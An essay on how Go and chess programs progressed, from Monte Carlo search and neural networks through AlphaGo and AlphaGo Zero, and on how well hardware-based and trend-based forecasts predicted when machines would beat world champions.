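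The search tree can correct these errors near the current position, but several simultaneous fights soon require a deeper search than it can manage. Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, tested leading programs of 2012 and 2013 on 15 small-board positions that White was winning because two white groups were safe. Competent players could easily keep both groups alive, but random play sometimes killed one. If each group survives in 60% of the simulated games, White wins only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of them, and the program rates Black as ahead.

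Most of the seven programs in this part of the study failed on more than half of the positions, even when they only had to put Black's chances at 50% or lower. Fuego didn't put Black's chances as low as 30% in any position, even with 128,000 simulations. The programs did better when Huang and Müller added stones to make one of the groups completely secure, which left only one fight to resolve. Fuego had lost a game to a professional in Barcelona in 2010 because of the same weakness. The professional regarded the game as over at move 12, but Fuego put its own chances near 50% for another thirty moves.

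Huang and Müller also tested 33 positions with a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other without losing its own stones. Increasing the number of simulations from 1,000 to 128,000 made little difference to most programs, although Aya improved from 27 correct answers to 32. Go knowledge generally mattered more. Zen and Steenvreter, which had a lot of it in their simulations, solved all 33 at their best. Fuego had no knowledge of seki in its simulations and failed on about half. GNU Go, an older program built around hand-written knowledge, solved 29.

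### Networks that learned from expert games

One way to supply knowledge was to train a program to predict the moves of strong players. By 2013 the best programs predicted about 41% of moves correctly, but they still played badly on their own. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained a much stronger player on the same task using a convolutional neural network, a design common in image recognition. The network applies small pattern detectors, called filters, across the whole board and feeds their output through further layers, which can respond to larger and more complicated shapes.

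Clark and Storkey's network had eight layers and learned from nearly 15 million positions in about four days on one graphics card. It chose its moves without looking ahead. The version trained on games from the KGS server predicted 44% of expert moves and beat GNU Go in 86% of games. It won 12% of games against Fuego, which had ten seconds a move to run simulations. Clark and Storkey put the network at about 4 or 5 kyu, a level that normally takes a person years of study to reach.

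Prediction accuracy does not fully explain this success. A smaller network by Clark and Storkey predicted only 37% of moves, fewer than some earlier programs, and still beat GNU Go about 70% of the time. They suspected that earlier programs had relied too heavily on the location of the last few moves, which helps to predict an expert's next move but not to find a good one, so they withheld that information from their network. Withholding it cannot be the whole explanation, because Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave their network the recent moves and it played even better.

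Maddison and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes on the same task:

| Network | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters per layer | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

By the Elo formula, the difference between the smallest and largest networks was about 1,200 points. The largest predicted moves about as well as a 6 dan amateur, who got 52% right on a small sample.

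These networks also reduced the number of moves that a search had to consider. The expert's move was among the largest network's ten highest-ranked moves 94% of the time. An alpha-beta search limited to ten moves would need only about 3 times as much work for each extra ply, rather than 16, but it would sometimes miss the right move. Maddison and colleagues instead used the network to guide a Monte Carlo search. With 100,000 simulations a move, the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games.

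### AlphaGo

AlphaGo came from a team that included Maddison, Huang and two of their co-authors. Its policy network, which suggests moves, learned from about 30 million positions from the KGS Go server and predicted 57% of expert moves. Silver and colleagues then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it toward moves that led to wins. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without search, it won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Monte Carlo program.

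The value network estimates who will win from a given position. According to Silver and Hassabis, many people had believed this was impossible in Go. Silver and colleagues first trained the network on complete KGS games, but it memorized the results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. They solved this by generating 30 million new positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network played against itself. The resulting network was almost as accurate as playing a position out repeatedly with that policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

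AlphaGo's search combines the two networks. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*), where *u*(*s*, *a*) is proportional to *P*(*s*, *a*)/(1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the average grade of the positions reached so far through that move, *P* is the probability that the policy network gives it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The earlier formula gave every untested move a large bonus, but AlphaGo's gives one only to untested moves with a high probability from the policy network. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo grades it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game.

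Silver and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing it. The versions below ran on a single machine at five seconds a move, and their ratings are on a scale that set Fan Hui at 2,908. Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program in the tournament, rated 1,929.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| All parts | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without simulated games | 2,177 |
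| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Search with the value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with simulated games only | 1,457 |

Removing the value network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, the smallest drop of the three. Removing the simulated games lowered it by 713 points, and removing the policy network lowered it by 813, even though a simpler move predictor replaced it. Without its value network, AlphaGo was still almost 500 rating points stronger than Crazy Stone. Better choice of moves therefore accounts for a large part of the advance, and the ability to evaluate a position without playing it out accounts for less than readers might expect from the attention given to the value network.

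The ratings also give some evidence on the additive rule, which predicts that two skills together raise the rating by the sum of their separate gains. Added to a version that uses only simulated games, the policy network raises the rating by 959 points and the value network by 620. Together they raise it by 1,433, a little less than the rule predicts. Added to a version that uses only the value network, the policy network raises the rating by 522 points and simulated games by 422. Together they raise it by 1,235, considerably more than the rule predicts. However, some pairs of versions played few games against each other, so differences of a hundred points or so may not mean much.

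Silver and colleagues point out that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* found no genuinely novel insight in AlphaGo's algorithms, and described them as known techniques, superbly engineered and run on fairly standard hardware. The hardware description fits the machine used in the single-machine tests, which had 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors. Training took much more computing, about a month on 50 graphics processors.

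### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo still depended on human games to start its training and on some hand-written knowledge. For example, a separate routine worked out whether each ladder would succeed and passed the answer to the networks. A ladder is a chase in which one side threatens capture move after move, sometimes across the whole board.

AlphaGo Zero used none of this. A single network both suggested moves and estimated the winner. Its only inputs were the current and recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was. The program also dropped the simulated games and relied on the network alone to grade positions. Silver and colleagues started the network with random settings and had the program play itself, running 1,600 search simulations for each move. The search usually chose better moves than the network alone, so they trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict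 who won. The improved network then made the search stronger, which produced better training examples for the next round.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. It used 4 of Google's specialized chips in that match, compared with 48 for the older version. This reduction in hardware applied only to play, not to training. In those three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself, which at 1,600 simulations a move implies roughly a trillion network evaluations.

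Human games proved a limited source of knowledge. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on KGS games. It remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. Switching to a residual network, a newer design, also raised the program's rating by more than 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

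### When growth in hardware counts

These events suggest that while programs lack one skill and nobody has a method for supplying it, growth in other skills hardly moves the crossing date. Once a method appears, all the hardware accumulated in the meantime becomes useful at once. A simple formula shows why. Let

strength = *A* + *g* × *D*

where *D* is the number of times computing power has doubled, *g* is the gain in Elo points from each doubling and *A* is the starting strength. Suppose that *g* is only 10 points under the old method. After ten doublings, the program has gained 100 points. If a new method then raises *g* to 60, the same ten doublings are worth 600 points, so the program jumps by 500 without any faster machine. It also improves six times as fast from then on.

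Monte Carlo tree search fits this pattern well, since it let Go programs benefit from processors that had previously helped them little. Neural networks fit it less well, because the method already existed. Maddison and colleagues trace the use of convolutional networks in Go back to 1994. A 2008 network by Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair predicted 34.6% of expert moves but could not play at any reasonable level. The smallest network that Maddison and colleagues tested played about as badly, losing almost every game to GNU Go, while the largest won almost every game. They write that earlier networks were small and had not used recent advances in computing power.

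So faster hardware was probably bringing the crossing date closer even between 2000 and 2006, by making larger networks practical, although this did not show in the strength of the programs. Wedd's plateau is good evidence that more speed did little for the programs of the time, but only weak evidence that it had no effect on the date. Progress also came from methods for training deep networks, which researchers had learned from image recognition, and from large collections of online games to train them on. A forecaster in 2006 could hardly have known that Go would require a network, or how large it would need to be.

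### Was judgement really the missing skill?

Programs may instead have lacked the narrower ability to calculate whether groups would live or die. With that ability, they could largely have scored positions accurately, as the example of the 15-stone group shows. The failures that Huang and Müller documented all involved the survival of groups. AlphaGo's ratings also lend this view some support, because removing the simulated games, which play a position out to the end, lowered its rating more than removing the value network did.

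But the networks of 2014 did not calculate ahead during a game, and they still beat GNU Go, which did. Maddison and colleagues gave their network the results of ladder calculations, which helped only a little. In Huang and Müller's tests, most programs gained less from running 128 times as many simulations than from better knowledge inside each simulation. If calculation had been the main thing missing, the extra simulations should have helped more. This test is not decisive, because the simulations covered the whole board, and a separate deep search of each fight might have helped more.

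The chess method probably stalled in Go because programs couldn't recognize, without playing out the fights, which groups would live. That ability counts as judgement, though much of it is judgement about life and death. AlphaGo Zero shows that such recognition can develop a long way before the simplest kind of calculation does. Ladders are among the first things human beginners learn, but Silver and colleagues were surprised to find that the program understood them much later in its training than other elements of the game.

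Recognition alone would not have beaten the top professionals in 2016, however. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's fully trained network rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui but almost 700 points below the version that beat Lee Sedol. Adding search raised the same network's rating to 5,185.

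## Forecasts worked out from hardware and search depth

In chess, each extra ply of search made a program stronger by a fairly regular amount, so a forecaster could use the growth in computing power to estimate when programs would reach a given rating. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, traces the idea to 1978, when James Gillogly and Monty Newborn independently charted playing strength against computing power. Newborn counted the positions that different programs searched in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, and compared the counts with the programs' tournament results.

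### The arithmetic for chess

Let *G* be the rating points gained from one more ply, *b* the factor by which one more ply multiplies the work, and *T* the time in which computing power doubles. Then

years per ply = *T* × log₂(*b*)

rating points per year = *G* / (*T* × log₂(*b*))

In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hsu put the gain per extra ply at 200 to 300 points, so 250 is a reasonable middle value. With 38 legal moves and alpha-beta pruning at its most effective, *b* is the square root of 38, or about 6.2. If computing power doubles every 18 months, searching one ply deeper takes 2.6 doublings, or 3.9 years, and programs gain about 63 points a year.

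The forecast also needs a starting gap in rating between machines and the world champion. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that Chess 4.x, the Northwestern program, passed a rating of 2,000 in 1979. Hsu put the world champion's level at about 2,900 on the same American scale, so the gap in the late 1970s was around 1,000 points.

| Assumed gain | Points per year | Years to close 1,000 points | Date, starting from 1978 |
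|---|---|---|---|
| 300 points a ply | 76 | 13 | 1991 |
| 250 points a ply | 63 | 16 | 1994 |
| 200 points a ply | 51 | 20 | 1998 |
| 200 points for ten times the computing | 40 | 25 | 2003 |

Deep Blue won in 1997, after 19 years, so the middle estimate is three years early and 200 points a ply is almost exactly right. The last row uses the Deep Blue team's planning rule, which *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes. It gives a later date because a tenfold speed-up adds about 1.3 plies, not one.

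The other inputs affect the estimate as much. If computing power doubles every two years instead of every 18 months, the middle estimate moves from 1994 to 1999. The starting rating is also doubtful. David Levy, the Scottish master who beat Chess 4.7 in a 1978 match, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that the program was at least 200 points weaker than he was. That would allow a rating of up to about 2,300 on the American scale, which would move the middle estimate to 1987. But Levy also accepted his interviewer's suggestion of roughly 2,000 or a little more.

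Chess enthusiasts used the same reasoning casually. In a newsgroup thread of March 1993, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), one contributor asked whether a program on the new 100 MHz Pentium could beat Kasparov. He estimated that the chip was four times as fast as its predecessor, which would let a program search not quite one ply deeper, and that each ply was worth 200 rating points. A program rated 2,400 would therefore reach 2,600 at best, still well below Kasparov.

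### How firm the gain per ply was

Most estimates of the gain came from programs playing copies of themselves. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had his chess machine, Belle, play versions of itself that searched one ply less. It gained an average of 246 points a ply at depths of 3 to 8. A second experiment, at depths of 4 to 9, gave 217, and other teams' programs later gave between 195 and 232.

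These figures agree well, but Heinz objects that each match in these experiments had only 16 to 80 games. If the deeper version wins a 20-game match 15–5, the best estimate of its lead is 191 points, but by his formula for the margin of error the true lead could be anywhere from about 40 to 480. Averaging several matches narrows the range but still can't show whether the gain is shrinking as the search gets deeper. A forecaster has to know that because the forecast always concerns depths that no machine has reached yet.

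Heinz therefore ran a much larger experiment with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, playing at least 1,050 games for each pair of depths between 5 and 12 plies. The gain did shrink as depth increased, with the deeper version winning less often and drawing more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same. In later tests at rebel13.nl, a chess programmer's site, Stockfish 9 gained about 200 points from an extra ply at depths of 5 to 7, but only 29 to 84 points at depths of 16 to 22. Some of that decline reflects the high share of draws between very strong programs.

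Gains in self-play may not carry over to games against people. A program that searches one ply deeper than its copy can exploit the mistakes that copy makes, but a human champion makes different ones. Depth settings are also imprecise. Heinz notes that a program set to a "fixed depth" usually searches some lines further and cuts others short, so two programs at the same nominal depth may do quite different amounts of searching.

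Thompson and colleagues avoided self-play by collecting the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 190 per ply. That is at the low end of the older estimates and would put the crossing in 1999. But software improved as hardware got faster, so some of the gain probably came from the software. The researchers cite a study in which a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 processor running at 100 MHz.

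### Deep Blue's builders forecast their own machine

In a 1990 article, Hsu and colleagues used search speed to forecast the rating of a successor to their chess machine, Deep Thought. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and was performing at just over 2,600. They planned a successor that would examine a billion, about 1,300 times as many. Each extra ply of search took six times the work, so the added speed would allow four more plies. At 200 points a ply, that would raise the rating by 800 points to 3,400, which was 500 points above Kasparov's record. They expected the speed alone to make the machine a serious challenger, and thought that with other improvements it might win "perhaps as soon as 1992".

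Hans Berliner, whose group at Carnegie Mellon had built the rival machine Hitech, reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. According to Regan, Berliner and his co-authors, who had run their own self-play experiments, found that such projections had repeatedly overestimated the real gain. They doubted that deeper search without more chess knowledge would produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Murray Campbell was an author of both papers.

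Deep Blue fell between the two projections. It arrived four to five years later than Hsu and colleagues had hoped, and it searched 200 million positions a second instead of a billion. By their rule, that speed should still have given it three extra plies and a rating lead of about 310 points over Kasparov, enough to expect a little over 5 points from six games. It scored 3½. If that score reflected its true strength, Deep Blue was about 360 rating points stronger than Deep Thought, or roughly 120 a ply, and some of that gain came from better evaluation of positions. Six games are too few to settle the figure, but the rule's overestimate is consistent with Heinz's experiment and Berliner's warning.

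So the forecast was wrong about both the engineering schedule and the value of an extra ply. The speed of chess machines depended on whether someone designed special chips and paid for hundreds of them, so it did not rise at the steady pace of ordinary computers. From Deep Thought in 1988 to Deep Blue in 1997, speed doubled about every 13 months. A forecaster who assumed that speed would double every 18 months and that each extra ply would add 200 or more rating points would have underestimated the hardware's speed and overestimated how much a given increase in speed would improve play.

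In the 1993 newsgroup thread, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, gave an example of a problem too deep for a few extra plies of search to solve. A pawn with no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns in its way wins some games, but in others the opponent surrounds and captures it. He expected players of Kasparov's class to survive the tactics and win positions like these.

### Levy's date of 1997

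One forecast made in the 1980s appears to have named the right year. Levy (1986) addressed the same question in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, and he later gave his answer as 1997 in his oral history and in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*. He told the Computer History Museum that he had plotted the ratings programs achieved against people each year and fitted a straight line, so despite the title, he did not work out the date from hardware.

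A record from before the match gives a different date from the one Levy recalled. In the 1993 thread, Jay Whitley reported that Levy's 1986 extrapolation, as graphed in a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn, projected 1994. The two dates may refer to different events, since a program could equal the champion's rating without winning a match, but Levy's recollection is weaker evidence than a printed prediction. Levy did not rely on the extrapolation himself. When experts were polled in 1989, he answered 2014, and he recalled that he had not expected Deep Blue to improve enough between its two matches with Kasparov to win the second.

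A calculation based on hardware could have given much the same date at about that time, but only from a suitable starting point. Hitech passed 2,400 in 1988, leaving about 500 points to gain. At 63 points a year, that gives 1996. Starting instead from Deep Thought, which was performing at 2,600 that year, gives 1993. After the match, Levy (1997) assessed Deep Blue's strength by comparing extrapolation from positions searched per second with extrapolation from yearly gains in strength. He placed it among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Karpov and Anand, but did not conclude that it was the best.

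### Hsu's plan for Go

In October 2007 Hsu predicted that a Go machine of world-champion level could be built within ten years using Deep Blue's method. He was then at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, organizing a student project to test the design. He calculated how fast a machine would have to be to search Go as thoroughly as Deep Blue had searched chess, which meant looking 12 plies deep in every line and properly evaluating the position at the end of each. He cited no measurement of how much each extra ply improves play in Go.

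The first obstacle was the size of the search. Hsu assumed about 200 legal moves a turn, so even with alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 14. He proposed adding null-move pruning, in which the program skips one side's turn and runs a shallow search. If that side is still well ahead after the opponent has moved twice in a row, the program drops the line, because a real move would presumably have left that side at least as well off. This assumption fails in some chess endgames, where every legal move is worse than passing would be. Go allows passing, so Hsu expected null-move pruning to be safer in Go.

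Using null moves repeatedly within the same search appeared to reduce the factor by which the search grows with each ply to about the fourth root of the number of legal moves. That factor is 3.8 for Go, less than the 6.2 for chess with alpha-beta alone. Hsu concluded that a machine no faster than Deep Blue could already search 12 plies in Go, provided it did not have to evaluate the final positions properly.

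To grade a position, the program had to work out which groups would live. Hsu estimated that one such life-and-death problem takes between 1,000 and 1,000,000 positions to solve, and that a typical game may have more than ten at once. If the groups affect one another, these numbers multiply, so ten problems of a million positions each would require searching 10⁶⁰ positions. Hsu proposed storing each result with a map of the points it depended on. Until someone plays on one of those points, the program can reuse the result anywhere in the search. A similar technique had brought no net gain in chess, where pieces range over the whole board and soon disturb the stored results. Most fights in Go stay local, so Hsu thought that grading a position might take no more computation than solving a single life-and-death problem.

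A Go machine would still have to examine up to a million positions for each one that Deep Blue would have graded directly, and Hsu expected faster hardware to make this possible. A single chip made with 2007 technology could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Combining 480 of these chips in one machine would increase the speed by at least another factor of 100, and ten years of progress in chipmaking would add a further factor of 100. Together, these gains would make the machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

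### How far the pruning assumption moves the date

If computing speed doubles every 18 months, hardware takes 5.7 years to become fast enough to search one ply deeper in Go with alpha-beta pruning alone, or 2.9 years if null moves work as well as Hsu hoped. Over 12 plies, the difference is 34 years.

These estimates assume that the machine has three minutes a move and that grading each final position requires the full million positions. With null moves, a 12-ply search reaches about 8 million final positions. Hsu's figures imply that a machine built in 2007 could search a trillion positions a second. It would finish in eight seconds, so there would have been no need to wait ten years. With alpha-beta alone, the search reaches 64 trillion final positions. Hsu's 2017 machine would need a week for each move, and hardware would not cut that to three minutes until about 2035, or about 2020 if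 grading took only 1,000 positions. Hsu's ten years lay within a range from "already possible" to nearly three decades, and his article included no experiments in Go to narrow it.

Regan explains that null-move pruning saves work by searching some lines less deeply, so a 12-ply search that uses it can miss things that a full 12-ply search would find. It also relies on recognizing when one side is well ahead, and Go programs were bad at that.

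Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a blog post responding to Hsu's article, focused on the computation needed to grade positions. Its author argued that settling whether a stone is alive can be as hard as choosing a move. The author also doubted the value of storing results, because nearby fights interact so much that tracking which results still hold would be slow and complicated. The author thought Monte Carlo search was "obviously" the most promising direction. Hsu's article had a sidebar on whether Monte Carlo methods could work in Go, but they played no significant part in his plan.

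### Does a right date by the wrong route earn credit?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol eight and a half years after Hsu's article appeared, and beat Ke Jie five months before Hsu's ten-year deadline. But it used neural networks and Monte Carlo search, whereas Hsu had predicted a win using Deep Blue's method. His full prediction therefore didn't come true, although nobody has shown that his machine would have failed.

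Hsu arguably deserves credit because more computing power helps many methods, so a forecaster may be able to predict the date without knowing which method will win. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. That is 12.9 doublings, which would take about 19 years at 18 months each, and the two matches were just under 19 years apart. The 7,500-fold increase is also close to Hsu's "gut feeling" that a trillion positions a second, or 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough.

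But the agreement is less impressive than it looks. The figure of 7,500 is a rough count of processors of very different kinds, which Thompson and colleagues say may be much too low, and it excludes the computing used in training. More importantly, nobody knew the multiple in advance. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, tried to set such thresholds by comparing machines with the human brain, and calculated that chess machines had reached champion level at about 3% of the brain's processing power. Since Go players use the same brains, a 3% threshold would have put the crossing for Go in 1997 as well, and a 100% threshold would have put it at about 2005.

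Even a forecaster who knew how much computing power improved Go programs on average would have faced a wide margin of error. Across 104 results since 1990, Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 rating points, almost the same as in chess. But computing power explained only 49% of the variation in Go programs' strength, compared with 88% in chess. Go programs were typically about 400 points stronger or weaker than their computing power predicted, compared with 180 points for chess programs. If computing power doubles every 18 months, hardware growth takes eight years to add 400 points in Go and a little under four years to add 180 points in chess.

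Hsu's forecasts seem to deserve partial credit. In 1990 his team had the right method for chess but predicted a date five years too early. His 2007 date for Go held up, although nobody used his method to get there. Both times he was recruiting support for a machine he wanted to build, which is a reason to expect early dates from him regardless of his calculations. A reader who took from his article only that machines might beat top professionals at Go by 2017 would have been better prepared than most people in the field, but investing in the custom chips would probably have lost money.

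## Forecasts made by extending the strength curve

Hsu's forecast for Go depended on the design of one machine. A forecaster can instead ignore how programs work, plot the strength of the best ones over time, and extend the line until it reaches the top professionals. By 2012, Go programs had played enough people to make this possible.

### The available data

Wedd's record of human–computer matches at computer-go.info lists the official games he knew of, with the handicap and often the hardware. His graph converts every grade and handicap to the amateur scale, on which a professional 9 dan is also a 9 dan, so each game tests whether a program plays at a particular level. According to American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012), the program Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9 dan, by 11 points with a five-stone handicap and then by 20 points with four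 stones. Four stones count as a difference of 3½ grades, so Zen had to play at about 5½ dan to have an even chance in the second game. Because one game is weak evidence, Wedd's graph allows a one-stone margin and marks only levels below 4½ dan as unlikely.

Wedd lists several weaknesses in the data. The programs ran on anything from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's 1,202 processors. The players' grades came from national and online systems that differ considerably, and he treated nearly all of them alike. A "leading program" could be about a grade weaker than the best one of its day.

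The KGS server provides a second record, based on far more games. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), a programmer's blog post, gives Zen's rank as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. The main doubt is how strong a player with those ranks was. Readers who commented on the post put a KGS 5 dan at about 3 dan in European tournaments. In June 2011, yoyoma wrote in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* that programs typically lost about one stone in longer games, and Zen's own profile on the server listed it as 5 dan for fast games and 4 dan for slower ones.

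The longest record of program strength is in Grace (2013), *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She concluded that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Part of her evidence is a series of prize matches in which the winner of the Ing Cup, a computer tournament, took large handicaps against young trainee professionals. Those handicaps fell by a little under a stone a year on average, but the record went from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and did not change for three years in another period. For other early dates she relied on estimates by people in the field. One of them, David Fotland, warned that the figures from before programs joined the KGS Go server were poor, because programs seldom played in human tournaments.

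A stone a year may be slightly too high. Wedd's conversion put Handtalk at about 6 kyu at the end of 1997. Zen was 5 dan in mid-2012, a gain of ten grades in fourteen and a half years, or about 0.7 stones a year.

### A forecast from mid-2012

In mid-2012, Zen was at 5 dan and the top professionals were at 9, a gap of four stones. Dividing that gap by a rate of progress gives the time needed to close it, and therefore a date. The last column below shows how much the date changes if the true gap was two stones smaller or larger.

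| Assumed rate | Stones a year | Crossing date | If the gap is off by two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen's pace on KGS since 2009 | 1.33 | mid-2015 | early 2014 to early 2017 |
| Grace's long-run average | 1 | mid-2016 | mid-2014 to mid-2018 |
| From Handtalk to Zen | 0.7 | spring 2018 | 2015 to 2021 |
| Half the long-run average | 0.5 | mid-2020 | mid-2016 to mid-2024 |

Grace's rate gives a date three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and eleven months before it beat Ke Jie. Half that rate gives a date only three or four years too late. Putting the crossing decades away would have required a rate below a quarter of a stone a year, slower than any in the table.

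An error of two stones is realistic, since the doubts about KGS ranks alone could account for it. Wedd's conversion can also introduce error by placing every professional 9 dan at the same level, though they differ a good deal. In late 2016 a contributor to the forum thread *Zen team to hold press conference November 9* quoted ratings for three 9 dans from a worldwide list of professionals: 3,238 for Cho Chikun, 3,507 for Lee Sedol and 3,623 for Ke Jie. By the Elo formula, Ke Jie would have won about 90% of games against Cho, and at 230 points a stone he was 1.7 stones stronger. Many of the 9 dans who played handicap games against programs in these years were, like Cho and Takemiya, champions of an earlier generation, so their results made the gap between programs and the best active player look smaller than it was. A forecaster who allowed for this would have moved the date later.

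Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, had made a forecast of this kind a year earlier. Shortly before the Lee Sedol match, Miles Brundage reported in his essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Yamashita had extended the trend as it stood in 2011 and expected programs to overtake the best humans in four years. That gives 2015, one year before Lee Sedol's defeat and two before Ke Jie's. Brundage's account is second-hand, linking to a history of computer Go apparently by the writer Peter Shotwell, and does not give the rate that Yamashita assumed. In October 2011, according to American Go E-Journal's *Shotwell Updates Computer Coverage, Challenges Kissinger* (2011), Zen had recently played 83 games in 24 hours as a KGS 4 dan and won 60 of them. The forecast therefore required programs to go from roughly 4 dan to 9 dan in four years, or about 1¼ stones a year, which was close to Zen's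 recent pace.

### The slowdown after 2012

Zen's rise stopped almost as soon as it had made these forecasts look plausible. The games below come from computer-go.info, and each is listed with the level it tested on Wedd's scale.

| Date | Professional | Handicap | Level tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 6 stones | just under 2 dan | Zen won |
| August 2011 | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 stones | 3½ dan | Zen won |
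| March 2012 | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 4 stones | 5½ dan | Zen won |
| March 2013 | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 stones | 5½ dan | Crazy Stone and Zen won one game of two |
| March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 stones | 5½ dan | Crazy Stone won, Zen lost |
| March 2015 | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 4 stones | 5½ dan | DolBaram won |
| March 2015 | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 3 stones | 6½ dan | Crazy Stone lost |
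| March 2016 | Koichi Kobayashi, 9 dan | 3 stones | 6½ dan | Zen won, DarkForest lost |

The level at which Zen could win rose by more than three stones in sixteen months, then by one stone in four years. Results in games without a handicap also suggest that progress slowed. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6 dan amateur, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015.

Ranks on KGS stalled at the same time. In March 2012 a version of Zen reached 6 dan and won 7 of its first 14 rated games there. The forum thread that reported this, *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), included a poll on when a program would hold 7 dan consistently. Of 27 voters, 22 said within two years, and nobody chose the option covering three to five years. The voters had a good record of recent progress, and most of them extended it. Zen did not reach 7 dan until January 2016, and then only briefly, reportedly after its developers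 had added neural networks.

Progress fell behind the trend partly because Zen's hardware stopped growing. The four PCs that beat Takemiya had 26 processor cores between them. In February 2016, when Zen beat the professional Atsushi Ida with four stones, it ran on one server with 20 cores at lower clock speeds. Newer cores do more work per cycle, so the server may have been as fast as the old cluster, but it was probably not several times faster. Grace found that each doubling of computing power added about 100 Elo points to a Go program's rating, and less at higher levels. Doubling Zen's computing power every 18 months between the two matches would have added about 260 points, or a little over one stone. At a stone a year, programs should have gained four stones over the period, but they gained about one, so static hardware accounts for perhaps a third of the three-stone shortfall.

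The rest probably came from the limits of Monte Carlo search, which handled several simultaneous fights badly. Even large numbers of processors had not fixed this. In *2010 Super Computer Go* (Shotwell, 2010), Olivier Teytaud described running MoGo on 800 cores of a supercomputer. MoGo had once beaten a top professional with a seven-stone handicap but had never done it again, and he thought seven stones were still too few. Two years later, Zen was winning with four stones on about a thirtieth as many cores.

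A forecaster who started again in March 2014, after the games with Yoda, would have had two more years of data but would probably have made a worse forecast. The gap on Wedd's scale was then 3½ stones. Grace's long-run rate still gave a good date, late 2017. But the handicap needed against a 9 dan had not changed since 2012, and extending that flat line gives no crossing. A compromise rate of a quarter of a stone a year gives 2028. That is almost exactly the pace at which Zen went from 6 dan to 7 dan between 2012 and January 2016, and the resulting wait is slightly longer than the ten years that Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, expected at about that time. Ignoring the most recent data would have improved the forecast, but it is hard to see how anyone could have known that in advance.

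### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Whether AlphaGo was a sudden jump above the trend depends on the version. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called its win over Fan Hui in October 2015 a "large, sudden jump in strength", but that version was slightly below a line rising one stone a year from Zen's 5 dan in mid-2012. The line had reached 8¼ dan by October 2015, and AlphaGo was at about 7⅔. That estimate starts from Fan's professional 2 dan, which is 6⅔ on Wedd's scale, and adds one stone because AlphaGo won eight of their ten games, counting the informal ones, which implies a lead of about 240 Elo points. The version that beat Lee Sedol five months later was 595 points stronger, which puts it above 10 dan and at least a stone over the line.

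Other Go programs of 2015 played at 5½ or 6 dan. AlphaGo was about two stones stronger than they were in October 2015, and four or more stones stronger in March 2016. At the pace of the previous four years, programs would have taken about sixteen years to improve by four stones.

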